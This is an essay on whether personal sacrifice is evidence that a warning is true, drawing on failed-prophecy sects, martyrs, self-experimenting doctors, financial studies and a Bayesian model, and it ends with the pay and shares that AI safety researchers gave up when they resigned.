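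Kelly has also been accused of overstating how far the book departs from the facts, and this seems partly right. He writes that every major claim in the book is false, yet he accepts that members kept believing for some days after the flood failed to arrive. He says that Martin recanted, but she explained that she had never really expected a physical pickup, which revises her prophecy at least as much as it withdraws it. He also says the researchers knew that their central claims were false. Most of what he found in the archive shows that they meddled in the study and hid it. That is bad, but people can meddle in a study and still believe its conclusions.

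His best evidence of dishonesty is a contradiction between two published accounts. The 1956 book counts 33 people at the meetings in Michigan, describes only eight of them as heavily committed, and reports that some members drifted away before the final deadline. But in 1957 Festinger wrote that Martin had 25 to 30 followers who "believed completely".

*When the Book About When Prophecy Fails Fails*, in Christian Scholar's Review, sides fully with Kelly and calls the study a con job. Even on a more generous view, the study provides little evidence about sacrifice, because it shows only that a handful of people, surrounded by impostors who encouraged them, kept up a version of their belief for a few days to a few weeks.

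### Other groups whose date passed

Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden (1962) studied a Pentecostal group, the Church of the True Word, which expected a nuclear war. Its members built and stocked fallout shelters fifty miles from the nearest city they thought a bomb would hit. On July 4 about 135 people went in, and 103 of them stayed for 42 days, until their prophet, Mrs. Shepard, told them to come out. The members decided that God had been testing them and using them to warn the world. They made no effort to win converts, although they had plenty of chances.

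Kelly cites this as a case in which neither conviction nor recruiting held up. But Balch and colleagues report that members stayed firm in their beliefs and went on expecting war, and Melton (1985), in *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation*, describes them testifying that the stay had strengthened their faith. The study therefore supports Festinger's prediction about conviction but not the one about recruiting. It is a weaker test, though, because members went back over the recorded prophecies and found that none had said an attack was imminent, which made the failure much easier to explain away.

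Robert Balch and his colleagues studied a clearer case. Leland Jensen, a chiropractor in Missoula, Montana, led a small sect that had broken away from the Baha'i faith. He announced that nuclear war would begin at 5:55 p.m. on April 29, 1980, and wrote that a religion without such a date lacked divine guidance. About 150 people in four states made plans to enter shelters. Many had run up bills they later had trouble paying, and some had moved almost 2,000 miles to be near him. The researchers joined the group's activities about a month before the date, openly and with Jensen's permission, and spent the day in the shelters.

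At 5:55 nobody said anything. A large group from one of the shelters went to a restaurant that evening and ate mostly in silence. Jensen set a second date, May 7, and then a third, which nobody seems to have believed. About 80 people had come to the dinner on the night before the war was due. Thirty-six came to the next one, on May 16, where Jensen brought a box of his books and told his followers to teach as they never had before, but nobody took a copy. By late September attendance had fallen to 11.

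Most of them still believed in Jensen, however. Six months later Balch and colleagues could find only four people in Missoula who had rejected him. But outside Montana, everyone in the Arkansas group left, as did nearly everyone in Colorado and Wyoming.

The Jehovah's Witnesses are a much larger movement with a longer record. *How Prophecy Succeeds* discusses four key dates between 1914 and 1975, and attributes the movement's changes of view more to new readings of biblical chronology than to failed predictions. Kelly reports that Joseph Zygmunt (1970) and Richard Singelenberg (1989) both found that failed dates reduced the Witnesses' recruiting. Kelly reports no comparison in either study between members who had given up a lot and those who hadn't.

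| Group | What members had given up | Belief afterward | Recruiting afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martin's followers, 1954 | A career in Laughead's case, much less for most | Prophecy faded within about a year, while belief in aliens lasted | Contact with the press for a few days |
| Church of the True Word | Money and work for shelters, 42 days underground | Firm | None |
| Jensen's sect, 1980 | Money for shelters, debts, long moves | Shaken, though most in Missoula still believed in Jensen | Stopped for months |
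| Jehovah's Witnesses, dates up to 1975 | Chiefly unpaid time spent preaching | Movement survived and revised its dates | Fell |

None of these groups showed the lasting rise in recruiting that Festinger predicted. Belief lasted better, though members usually kept their faith in a leader or a wider body of teaching and dropped the failed date.

### Do such groups survive?

Scholars of religion have mostly rejected the claim that groups recruit more after a failed prophecy, but they still accept that groups tend to survive one. Melton argued that "times of testing tend to strengthen, not destroy, religious groups." In his view a prophecy is only one part of a group's beliefs, so members can fall back on the others. They also reinterpret the prediction as something invisible. For example, the English prophet Joanna Southcott announced in 1814, at the age of 64, that she would bear a holy child.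 She died without having one, and a follower said the child had gone straight from her womb to heaven. He lost his credibility by predicting that the child would return in 1820, and his successor gave no date for the return.

Dawson (1999) reviewed a larger set of cases and also concluded that many groups survive failed prophecies. A philosopher of religion makes a similar point for general readers in Snopes' *Can QAnon Survive Another ‘Great Disappointment’ on March 4?* (2021), writing that apocalyptic movements rarely just dissolve when a prophecy fails and that some have come out stronger.

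Kelly (2025), in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, argues that this is an illusion caused by survivorship bias. A group that lasts a century leaves books, buildings and descendants, but one that collapses in a month may leave nothing. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 100 groups make a failed prediction and 20 survive. If scholars find all 20 survivors but only 10 of the 80 that collapsed, two-thirds of their 30 cases will be survivors, although the true survival rate is one in five.

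Kelly also argues that the known cases don't support the optimists. Of the five groups that he says Melton used as examples of survival, two fell apart immediately, one lost a large share of its members, and nobody can verify what happened to another. Dawson listed a Canadian group as a survivor although his own source said it was defunct. His table also lists Martin's followers, the Millerites and one other group as having survived "for a time", a description that fits any group that later ended.

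This is a strong criticism of the earlier reviews, but "fatal" implies that failed prophecies cause such groups to end, not just that the groups usually end. Showing this would require knowing how long similar groups last without a failed prophecy. Kelly himself quotes a historian of UFO culture who says that some local saucer clubs of the 1950s lasted only a few months. Martin's group might have broken up by the summer of 1955 even if she had never predicted a flood.

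Kelly and Melton agree more about which groups last. Kelly finds that groups do better when they base their predictions on a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, than on a leader's private revelations. That fits the Missoula case, where Jensen's followers returned to the basic teachings of a faith more than a century old. Martin's followers had less to return to beyond a general belief in aliens.

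Survivorship bias can also distort the evidence about individuals. A man who sold his house for a prophecy and stayed in the group can tell an interviewer how his faith survived. One who left in disgust may have moved away, and may not want to discuss it. A researcher who arrives afterward will meet more of those who stayed, and could easily conclude that people who lose their houses become unshakeable. Festinger and Balch both avoided part of this problem by joining before the predicted date. Hardyck and Braden relied on interviews afterward, and 32 people in their case entered the shelters but left before the end.

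### Did those who gave up more hold on longer?

In Martin's group, the people who had given up the most probably did keep believing longer, at least in a broad sense. The Laugheads lost a job, their home in Michigan and, for a while, a daughter, and they were still studying alien messages years later. One newcomer went out for a drink with her boyfriend after the first disappointment and never came back. But the people who sacrificed most had also believed most to begin with. The Laugheads had been convinced enough to become missionaries for one religion and then for another, while the newcomer had presumably never believed very much.

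They also had more company. Balch and colleagues point out that followers who were alone when the prophecy failed were the most likely to leave Martin. Martin and the Laugheads were in a house full of people and had an explanation for the failure by morning.

The Missoula study has the same difficulty. People who had moved hundreds of miles to live near Jensen had given up more than those who remained in Arkansas, and the believers in Missoula were far more likely to stay in the group. Their sacrifice may explain this, but so may their new surroundings. They were living among friends who shared their belief, near the man who had made the prediction, while the people in Arkansas had to make sense of its failure by themselves. Balch and colleagues think the decisive factor is whether members are together when the prophecy fails and quickly hear an agreed reason for it. This also helps explain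 why the True Word group, whose shelters had an intercom, came out in much better spirits.

Some of the evidence from Missoula seems to contradict this. Three of the four defectors there had been central figures, and their leaving shocked everyone else. The strength of this evidence depends on what share of the believers were central. If three-quarters were, we would expect three of four defectors to be central by chance. Still, the defections show that having a central role did not guarantee that someone would stay.

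Sacrifice can also wear people out. Members of the sect told the researchers that they were burnt out because they had worked feverishly and used up their resources before April 29. They lost one shelter because they could no longer pay the rent. Under dissonance theory, what people have given up is a reason for them to continue, but people who have given up everything may lack the energy or money to do so.

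No study of these groups separates the effect of sacrifice from the effects of earlier conviction and the company of other believers. Doing so would require a record of each person's conviction beforehand, as it would for researchers who resign, because later accounts are unreliable. In Missoula, several members who had presented themselves as true believers in April insisted by May that they had always been sceptical. Offering members a choice between earlier and later money, as economists did with Harold Camping's followers in 2011, would measure conviction better. A researcher could then look for pairs of equally convinced members in the same congregation, one of whom had sold a house for the prophecy while the other had tried to and found no buyer. Such a study would be hard to arrange and would include very few people.

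The longest follow-up, *Fifteen Years of Failed Prophecy* (Balch, Domitrovich and colleagues, 1997), suggests that people who have made sacrifices for one failed prediction may become harder to convince of the next. Jensen and his deputy, Neal Chase, set 20 dates between 1979 and 1995, most of them for the destruction of New York. The two leaders never seemed discouraged. After two failures Chase declared that they hadn't made a mistake, "not even a teeny eeny one". They had staked their authority on the dates and stood to lose it by admitting error, so their enthusiasm may reflect a wish to protect that authority as much as the sacrifices they had already made. It may not even show what they believed, since Jensen later conceded that he had been "grasping at straws" with his third date in 1980.

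Ordinary members built no more shelters. They prepared less for each new date and were less upset when it passed. Members who had been through the failures of the 1980s were the least likely to take later predictions seriously, and one official of the sect said that people would be really shocked if a prediction came true. Most members still believed in Jensen's mission.

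## Whether people who stake their own money or safety are more often right

The followers of failed prophets were sincere and wrong, but their cases don't show how often sincere people are wrong, because researchers chose to study predictions that were bound to fail. A fair test needs people who might have turned out to be right. Philosophers and theologians have long argued about one such case, the Christian martyrs.

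### Witnesses who were ready to die

Blaise Pascal wrote in his *Pensées* that he believed only those histories whose witnesses would let their throats be cut. He was thinking of Chinese chronicles, which seemed to go back further than the Bible allowed. William Paley, an English clergyman, made a similar argument at length about the first Christians in *A View of the Evidences of Christianity* (1794). They spent their lives in danger and hardship because of what they claimed to have witnessed, and Paley thought people don't suffer like that for a story they have invented.

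Friedrich Nietzsche argued in section 53 of *The Antichrist* that a martyr's death does not prove his cause true. He doubted that any martyr had ever had anything to do with truth, and quoted his own *Zarathustra*: "blood is the worst witness of truth". He also thought martyrs had done great harm because their deaths seduced others into believing. Henrich later called acts that persuade in this way credibility-enhancing displays.

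Paley and Nietzsche were partly talking about different people. An apostle who said he had met Jesus after the crucifixion would have known whether he was making it up. If his sufferings convince us that he wasn't, he could still have been honestly mistaken, misled by a vision brought on by grief or a memory that became exaggerated over the years. A Christian who died for his faith in Rome two centuries later had only heard the story from other people, so his death is evidence that he believed them.

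The argument has a historical weakness even for the apostles. A death is good evidence of sincerity only if the person could have escaped it by recanting. The Book of Acts reports that Herod had the apostle James killed with a sword, but not that he offered to spare James if he recanted. The stories about how most of the other apostles died date from much later. If an apostle's enemies would have killed him whatever he said, his death is not good evidence of sincerity, just as the researcher's resignation is not if she would have left because of burnout anyway. Paley's version is stronger here because it relies on years of hardship that the apostles could have ended by keeping quiet.

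Suppose an AI researcher resigns and says that her company skipped a safety test and that AI will probably kill everyone within ten years. Her sacrifice is much stronger evidence for the first claim than for the second. She was there when the company skipped the test, so if she is sincere she is probably right about it. The second claim is a forecast, and her sincerity rules out few of the ways she could be mistaken.

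### How much a sincere warning should move a listener

Nietzsche went too far, because a sacrifice that proves only sincerity can still be some evidence that a warning is true. To work out how much, a listener needs four probabilities:

- *s* is the probability that the speaker is sincere, judged before she gives the warning.
- *a* is the probability that a sincere person warns if the danger is real.
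- *b* is the probability that a sincere person warns if it isn't.
- *c* is the probability that an insincere person warns. It is the same either way, because an insincere person warns for reasons that have nothing to do with the danger.

If the danger is real, the chance of hearing a warning is *sa* + (1 − *s*)*c*. If it isn't, the chance is *sb* + (1 − *s*)*c*. Dividing the first by the second gives the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the warning is if the danger is real:

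(*sa* + (1 − *s*)*c*) / (*sb* + (1 − *s*)*c*)

In an invented example, sincere people warn of a danger 60% of the time when it is real and 30% of the time when it isn't, while insincere people warn 90% of the time regardless. If the speaker is as likely to be sincere as not, a warning is (0.30 + 0.45) / (0.15 + 0.45), or 1.25, times as likely when the danger is real as when it isn't. A listener who starts with a credence of 10% in the danger, or odds of 1 to 9, multiplies those odds by 1.25 and ends with 1.25 to 9, or a credence of 12.2%.

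If the speaker now gives up a fortune and the listener becomes 95% sure that she is sincere, the ratio rises to 1.86 and his credence to 17.2%. If he were completely sure, the ratio would be 2 and his credence 18.2%. No sacrifice could raise it further, because when *s* is 1 the formula reduces to *a*/*b*. That fraction measures the speaker's competence, or how much better than chance she is at telling real dangers from imaginary ones.

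The last two columns of the table are for a more discerning speaker, who still warns of 60% of real dangers but raises a false alarm only 6% of the time.

| Chance that the speaker is sincere | Ratio, 30% false alarms | Listener's credence | Ratio, 6% false alarms | Listener's credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.25 | 12.2% | 1.56 | 14.8% |
| 95% | 1.86 | 17.2% | 6.03 | 40.1% |
| 100% | 2 | 18.2% | 10 | 52.6% |

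When a listener suspects a lie, a discerning speaker persuades him hardly more than a mediocre one does. Once he trusts them both, the discerning speaker persuades him far more. A sacrifice therefore tells the listener most when the speaker has good judgment but he doubts her honesty. Nietzsche would be right in two cases. If the speaker has no more insight than a coin toss, *a* equals *b* and the ratio is 1 however much she gives up. If the listener never doubted her sincerity, the sacrifice tells him nothing new.

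The benefit also depends on how many of the warnings come from insincere people. If insincere people warned only 10% of the time instead of 90%, a warning from a speaker with a 50% chance of being sincere would already raise the listener's credence to 16.3%, and proof of her sincerity could add only another two percentage points. Someone who thinks the AI industry is full of paid alarmists can therefore learn more from a resignation than someone who thinks few people would fake the worry.

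Raising *s* from 50% to 95% takes a sacrifice that sincere people are 19 times as likely to make as insincere people. In the earlier example of burnt-out researchers, sincere people were at most four times as likely to resign, so a resignation would raise the listener's credence only to 14.9%.

A listener should also count the people who could have warned and didn't. Suppose ten sincere researchers decide independently, each with the same 60% chance of warning if there is a danger and 30% chance if there isn't. If three of them warn, which is the number to expect when there is no danger, the listener's credence should fall from 10% to less than 2%, because each warning doubles the odds of danger and each silence multiplies them by 0.4/0.7. If six warn, it should rise to about 43%. Real researchers read the same papers and talk to each other, so their warnings and silences are weaker evidence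 than this. Contracts may also keep some of them silent. But newspapers report the resignations and not the colleagues who stayed, so readers tend to see only the evidence on one side.

The formula's accuracy depends on the value of *a*/*b*, and nobody has a record from which to calculate that value for forecasts of human extinction. Other fields offer at least a rough idea of how well people judge when they risk their own health or money on a belief.

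### Two doctors who drank bacteria

In 1892, cholera killed more than 8,000 people in Hamburg. Robert Koch had identified the bacterium that causes the disease, but Max von Pettenkofer, one of Germany's most eminent doctors, thought it could not start an epidemic without the right conditions in the local soil. To prove it, Pettenkofer, then 73, drank a culture of the bacteria. He first neutralised his stomach acid so that nobody could say it had saved him. He had some diarrhoea but didn't fall seriously ill, and he took this as a victory over Koch.

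In 1984 Barry Marshall, an Australian doctor, drank a culture of the bacterium now called *Helicobacter pylori*. He and his colleague Robin Warren suspected that it caused stomach inflammation and ulcers, which most doctors blamed on stress and acid. An examination beforehand had shown that Marshall's stomach was healthy. Within days he was vomiting, and a second examination showed inflammation and the bacteria. He and Warren won the Nobel Prize in 2005.

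Pettenkofer and Marshall were both sincere experts who risked their health, but only Marshall was right. An observer who knew only what they had swallowed couldn't have told which one to believe, and one who went by reputation would have picked Pettenkofer.

The two experiments also differ as evidence of what each man believed. Pettenkofer drank his culture to show that it was safe, while Marshall expected his to make him ill. Someone who thought Marshall's culture harmless would have had less to fear from drinking it, so his willingness to drink it was poor evidence that he believed his theory about the bacterium, though excellent evidence that he wanted an answer.

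Marshall's stronger evidence was that his healthy stomach became inflamed soon after he took a dose of bacteria. That is a good reason to suspect the bacteria, whatever one thinks of Marshall. But he had shown only that they could cause inflammation. Establishing that they cause ulcers took other studies, including trials of antibiotics in patients.

Pettenkofer's result was much less informative than he thought, because many people who swallow cholera bacteria get only mildly ill or stay well. If, say, four in five people escape serious illness, his escape was only 1.25 times as likely under his theory as under Koch's.

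Two famous cases can't show how often people who experiment on themselves are right, and historians probably remember the spectacular ones. But the cases do help show that a resignation lacks a test of the belief. Marshall took a personal risk and then had his stomach examined again, which gave evidence about his claim. A researcher who gives up her shares also takes a risk, but doing so produces no evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

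### The managers who bought houses

Studies of people who stake money have larger samples. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) studied 400 mid-level managers in securitisation, the business of bundling loans such as mortgages into investments. They were chosen from the attendance list of the industry's largest conference in 2006. These managers should have known more than almost anyone about American mortgages, and many had to understand how to price the bundles. House prices in 20 large American cities doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell by more than 30% over the next five years.

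After the crash, many people suspected that people on Wall Street had expected it and kept selling anyway. Cheng and colleagues tested this by looking at what Wall Street managers had done with their own homes. A manager who knew that prices were about to collapse might still have misled his customers for a bonus, but he would have sold his own home, or at least not bought more property.

The comparison groups were 400 analysts who covered large companies outside homebuilding and 400 lawyers who didn't specialise in property. In 2005, the managers bought a second home or moved to a more expensive one about 12 times per 100 homeowners, compared with 7 for the analysts and 8 for the lawyers. After adjustment for age and for how many people already owned several homes, the gap with the analysts was statistically significant, but the gap with the lawyers was not. The managers were no more likely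 than the analysts to sell homes before the crash.

In 2004 and 2005, managers in Southern California made about 22 more home purchases a year per 100 homeowners than analysts there did. Around New York, where the housing bubble was much smaller, the difference was between 5 and 6. The Californian comparison covers only 52 people. Over the whole decade, the managers' buying and selling left them 2.7 percentage points worse off than the analysts, measured against what each person would have earned by keeping the houses they owned in 2000. Managers who sold mortgage investments did about 6 points worse than those who bought them, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the sellers knew the investments were bad.

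A rival explanation is that the managers bought nicer houses because they had more money. The incomes on their mortgage applications were about 37% higher in the boom than before it. But managers who expected a crash would also have expected their bonuses to stop, and would have bought cheaper houses relative to their incomes than other people did. Cheng and colleagues found little sign of this, though their income data are noisy. In 2007–2009, the managers were also quicker than the other groups to sell the homes they had bought in the boom, which suggests that they had overestimated how long their high pay would last.

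The typical loan was about 80% of the price in all three groups, so the managers were not passing the risk to their banks by borrowing nearly the whole price. Cheng and colleagues couldn't see the managers' other investments, and some may have protected themselves by betting against housing shares. The evidence also doesn't show what the managers thought of the riskiest mortgages, which poorer people had taken out on other kinds of houses.

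The managers had inside knowledge and their own money at stake, and on average they still got it wrong. Pricing mortgages for a living evidently didn't make them good at forecasting house prices. Training AI models may be no better preparation for forecasting AI's effects on the world. But this evidence covers only one boom and crash, and perhaps nobody could have identified the bubble from the information available. In Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2012), an early draft of the study, lawyers who specialised in property did better with their own homes than the managers did, so some kinds of expertise may have helped even if the managers' kind didn't.

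The study also suggests that people who reassure the public may believe what they say, since the managers' purchases indicate that many of them sincerely thought housing was a good investment. An AI executive who keeps his shares and plays down the danger may also be sincere, but that would be no more reason to believe him than the managers' second homes were a reason to buy in Los Angeles.

### Chief executives who held on to their options

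Investors often like a chief executive to have a lot of his own money in the company. Part of that money is usually in share options, which let him buy shares at a fixed price for up to about ten years. If the market price rises well above the fixed price, he can use the options, sell the shares and put the money somewhere safer. He has a strong reason to do so, because his salary and reputation already depend on the company. A chief executive who holds on to the options instead is staking money on the belief that the price will keep rising.

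Malmendier and Tate (2004), in *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment*, studied the chief executives of 477 large American companies between 1980 and 1994. They reasoned that a cautious executive would have exercised at least some of his stock options by the fifth year if the shares had risen 67% above the exercise price. Of the 113 executives who had faced that choice at least twice, they classified 58 as overconfident for repeatedly holding on to their options.

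If these executives knew something the market didn't, holding on should have paid. Malmendier and Tate compared their returns with what they would have made by cashing in during the fifth year and buying the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The executives beat the index only 45.86% of the time, and their average return was not reliably better than the index's. Someone picking large companies at random might do about as well, since a few big winners usually pull the index above the typical share. But the executives were running those companies, and they took a large risk with their own wealth for no reliable extra return on average.

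Malmendier and Tate considered several other reasons why an executive might hold on:

- He may have had good news about the company that he couldn't share. But the executives who held on tended to do so again and again, and nobody has good news every year.
- He may have been signalling confidence to investors. Malmendier and Tate doubt it, because the financial press pays little attention to when executives use their options.
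- He may have enjoyed risk, or wanted to put off paying tax. Neither explains why some executives also kept buying more shares in their own companies, or why those who held on let their companies' investment depend so heavily on the cash available.
- He may have been too lazy to deal with it. Yet among executives who held an option until its final year, more than 68% had made other transactions in their own portfolios during the previous two years.

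Some of the chief executives labelled "overconfident" may be less capable rather than too sure of themselves. *What Is CEO Overconfidence?* (Kaplan, Sorensen and Zakolyukina, 2020) compared detailed personality assessments of chief executives with a version of the overconfidence measure based on holding an option until it is about to expire. The executives picked out by this measure tended to score lower on general ability. Either explanation gives an investor reason to doubt that a boss's large personal stake shows he judges the company's prospects well.

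### What the self-employed give up

People who start a business often stake years of income on its success. *Does entrepreneurship pay?* (Hamilton, 2000) found that most of them would have earned more as employees, with a median gap of 35% after ten years in business. Lower ability among the self-employed did not explain the gap, and Hamilton concluded that they get substantial benefits besides money, such as being their own boss.

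One could also conclude that people who stake their own money are too optimistic. A woman who opens a restaurant and earns 35% less than she did as an accountant may have misjudged the restaurant trade, or she may have known the odds and hated accountancy. We can't tell which from her lost income. The same difficulty arises with a researcher who leaves an AI company, because leaving brings peace of mind.

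Later research has revised estimates of what the self-employed earn. Hamilton relied on a household survey, and surveys tend to miss very high incomes. Bhandari, Kass and colleagues (2024), in *On the Nature of Entrepreneurship*, used American tax records for 2000–2015, which include those incomes. They estimate that at 55, people who have tried self-employment earn $134,000 a year on average, compared with $79,000 for similar people who have nearly always been employees. But about 57% of the long-term self-employed still earned less than comparable employees, and this majority received only 16% of all the income that the long-term self-employed earned.

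Going into business can be a good bet that most people lose. Suppose that of 100 people who do it, 57 end up $20,000 a year worse off and 43 end up $60,000 a year better off (invented figures). The average gain is $14,400 a year. A count of how many were "right" to leave their jobs would show that most were wrong, though each of them had made a sensible bet. Similarly, a warning of a 10% risk of catastrophe can be well calibrated even though usually no catastrophe follows.

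Dillon and Stanton (2017) point out in *Self-Employment Dynamics and the Returns to Entrepreneurship* that people who are unsure how much they will earn can try self-employment and go back to a paid job if it disappoints. The option to go back makes trying self-employment worth more than the earnings gap in any one year suggests. According to InvestmentNews' *Who is wealthier — entrepreneurs or salaried workers?*, the economist Gustavo Manso followed the same people for about three decades and found that entrepreneurs earned more on average over their lifetimes because those who failed quit quickly.

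An entrepreneur needs less confidence to start a company than her decision suggests, since she can test her belief for a couple of years and drop it. A researcher who resigns over AI can usually find another job, but she can't get her unvested shares back if she changes her mind, so her resignation is better evidence of conviction. The entrepreneur, however, can see from her sales figures when she is wrong.

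### Whether high stakes make people think better

The homeowners and executives were risking a lot, so they may have thought hard, but this would make them more accurate only if more checking leads to better answers. People often rely on the same assumption when they defend a costly warning by saying that nobody would throw away a fortune without checking the reasoning first.

Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested whether people answer more accurately when more money is at stake. They gave 1,236 students in Nairobi questions that people are known to get wrong. Some students could earn a bonus of about $1.30 for a correct answer, and others could earn about $130, which was more than the typical student's monthly income.

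Someone who hears a sincere warning and forgets how unlikely the danger seemed beforehand will overestimate it. People make the same mistake with medical tests. In one problem, 1% of women have breast cancer, and a scan detects 80% of the cancers but also gives a positive result to 9.6% of healthy women. Out of 1,000 women, about 8 have cancer and a positive scan, while about 95 are healthy and have a positive scan. A woman with a positive scan therefore has a 7.8% chance of having cancer (8 out of 103). Most people guess far too high because they ignore how rare the disease is.

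The students were also given two questions with tempting wrong answers. In one, they had to work out the price of a ball when a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 shillings, but many people say 10. In the other, they had to decide which cards to turn over to check whether a rule was true. The table gives the results for each type of question.

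| Type of question | Correct with a $1.30 bonus | Correct with a $130 bonus | Extra time with the larger bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trick questions | 38% | 48% | 35% |
| Rare-event problems, in percentages | 11% | 8% | 47% |
| Rare-event problems, in whole numbers | 25% | 33% | 52% |
| Card puzzle about colours and numbers | 19% | 14% | 30% |
| Card puzzle about the drinking age | 59% | 62% | 28% |

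Students worked longer on every task when the bonus was $130 rather than $1.30, but only the improvement on the trick questions was statistically significant. In another task, they estimated quantities after seeing an irrelevant number based on their phone number and year of birth. This number influenced their estimates just as much with the larger bonus as with the smaller one.

Enke and colleagues had asked 68 researchers and students familiar with such experiments to predict the results. On average, they expected the larger bonus to improve performance by about 25%.

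The students who thought longer may have stopped themselves from hastily answering "10". But thinking longer about the cancer problem doesn't help someone who doesn't know how to combine the two percentages, and Enke and colleagues suggest that this is why the money did so little. An extra minute on a problem was associated with only about a one-percentage-point higher chance of getting it right. A researcher who estimates the chance of human extinction has a problem more like the cancer one, except that nobody can show her the correct method afterwards.

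The students worked alone for about an hour, while she can spend months on the question, read the research and argue with people who disagree. High stakes might improve her estimate by motivating her to do those things, and the experiment couldn't detect that effect.

People who bet could also be right more often without the stakes improving anyone's thinking. This would happen if people who don't know the answer tend to realise it and refuse to bet. The results from the Nairobi students offer little support for this. Their average confidence in their answers to the rare-event problems was 5.3 on a scale from 0 to 7, though most of those answers were wrong. People that sure of a wrong answer would probably have bet on it.

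The students' bonus also rewarded correct answers, but a resignation does so only in part. A researcher deciding whether to give up $1 million has a strong reason to find out whether the danger is real, since otherwise she may lose the money for nothing. Once she has left, a more accurate estimate won't bring the money back.

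## What AI safety researchers have given up

The sums in the earlier examples were invented. Real AI safety researchers have given up money in several ways, and headline figures are often a poor measure of how much they lost.

| What the person does | What an observer needs to know | When the loss happens | What may come back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works for less, often at a nonprofit | The best job she could really have got | Every year she stays | Influence, or a better-paid job later |
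| Leaves before her shares vest | How many would have vested, and how soon | The day she leaves | Publicity, or a good job elsewhere |
| Risks losing shares she already owns | How likely she thought the loss was | Perhaps never | The shares themselves |
| Pledges her shares to charity | How much she keeps, and whether she can back out | When she hands them over | A say in where the money goes, tax relief, admiration |
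| Enters a field before it pays | What she could have earned elsewhere at the time | In the early years | High pay and status if the field grows |

### What a nonprofit salary costs

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 for METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. He later wrote on X that humanity may not survive the race to build machines smarter than people. Typical pay gives some idea of how much money a move like his costs.

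People in the field put the starting salary for a researcher on OpenAI's Preparedness team, which studies dangerous capabilities, at $310,000 to $460,000 a year, and METR's pay for senior researchers at up to $450,000. Someone who could get the top of either range gives up $10,000 a year in salary by choosing METR, plus the shares that OpenAI also pays its staff. If those shares are worth $500,000 a year, which is a rough guess, she gives up $510,000 a year in total.

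Pay also varies a lot among nonprofits. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has paid its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, about $600,000 a year and its president, Nate Soares, about $235,000. The table shows what someone would give up by taking each of these salaries instead of $460,000 and shares at OpenAI.

| Nonprofit salary | Given up if the shares are worth nothing | If they are worth $250,000 a year | If they are worth $500,000 a year |
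|---|---|---|---|
| $235,000 (Soares) | $225,000 | $475,000 | $725,000 |
| $450,000 (METR, top of range) | $10,000 | $260,000 | $510,000 |
| $600,000 (Yudkowsky) | −$140,000 | $110,000 | $360,000 |

Most of the sacrifice is in shares, the hardest part to value. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day, 19 November 2026, and fell below the offer price of $83 five days later, according to Infobae's *Estudiantes prometieron en 2009 donar el 10% de sueldo* (2026). If someone left just before the listing, the shares she gave up could have been worth a quarter less by the following week than she thought.

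The comparison with METR probably understates the gap, because OpenAI's range is for new researchers and METR's is for senior ones. Someone who qualifies for the top of METR's range could probably earn more than $460,000 at OpenAI. But in California, tax would have taken about half of the extra income.

This assumes that OpenAI would have hired her. A physicist who earned $90,000 at a university and then joins METR gets a large raise, regardless of what OpenAI pays. Soares used to be a software engineer at Google and Microsoft, so his potential pay elsewhere is fairly easy to estimate. Yudkowsky's is much harder to estimate because companies don't advertise jobs like his.

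A low salary has one advantage over a resignation as evidence of sincerity, because the person keeps choosing it. A researcher who gives up $200,000 a year for five years has had plenty of time to change her mind, while someone who resigns on impulse may soon regret it.

### The shares Daniel Kokotajlo was ready to lose

Kokotajlo's shares had already vested when he left OpenAI in April 2024. The paperwork for the non-disparagement agreement indicated that he would lose them unless he signed within 60 days. In June, he wrote on X that he and his wife had thought hard about it and decided that his freedom to speak mattered more than the shares. In a comment on LessWrong, he said the shares were hard to value but would probably have made up at least 85% of his family's net worth.

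Kokotajlo kept the roughly $2 million in OpenAI shares that people often say he gave up. After Vox published an account of the agreements in May 2024, OpenAI said it would not cancel anyone's vested shares, and it released most former employees from their promise not to criticise it.

His refusal is still about as good evidence of sincerity as if he had lost everything, because what matters is what he expected when he refused. If, for illustration, he thought there was a 90% chance that OpenAI would carry out its threat, refusing had an expected cost of $1.8 million. The expected cost would have been small only if he had thought OpenAI was very unlikely to carry out its threat, and he refused before the press had given OpenAI any reason to back down.

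If $2 million was 85% of what his family owned, losing it would have left them with about $350,000.

Kokotajlo has since gained a good deal of influence. He leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Amuse on X, a political newsletter hostile to the campaign for AI regulation, notes that a single philanthropic fund recommended more than $2 million for the group in 2025. That money isn't his to keep, but many people would value running a well-funded organisation. He probably couldn't have counted on doing so in April 2024.

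### Jacob Coxon's two sets of shares

Coxon joined OpenAI in 2023 and worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, images and code. A friend tried to persuade him that this work could be dangerous for the world, but he carried on, Hindustan Times reports. A former colleague described him as a "normal researcher". In 2026 he moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety. He switched from pretraining to safety research there a week before he resigned, according to Free Press Journal, but the change didn't relieve his feeling of impending doom.

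He announced his resignation on X on 8 September, after four months at the company and two months before any of his shares would have vested. Mills does not estimate what the shares were worth. Even with an estimate, one would have to decide what to compare his choice with.

Suppose, using invented figures, that his grant was worth $2 million and vested evenly over four years, with a first instalment of $250,000 after six months. He could have kept that instalment by waiting until November to give the same warning, so speaking in September cost him $250,000 and two months' salary. Leaving the industry for good also cost him the other $1.75 million and several years of salary. An admirer will tend to quote the larger figure and a critic the smaller one. Either can be correct, depending on whether the question is how much he gave up by leaving the industry or by speaking two months earlier.

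He also kept his shares in OpenAI, which cushioned his loss. He told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up" Anthropic's valuation, which was true, but he could still gain from a rise in OpenAI's. He already owned a small fortune, which would make it easier to say, as he did, that the financial cost had barely entered into his decision.

On 9 November, the political scientist Rob Reich asked Coxon at Stanford why he hadn't given up the OpenAI stake. Coxon agreed that it was "blood money" and said, "I like money, bro." NDTV reports that he said he would donate it if he thought that would change anything. When Reich suggested that giving it away would increase his moral authority, Coxon replied that Reich could also stop asking. He added that he wasn't sure he had been right to leave Anthropic.

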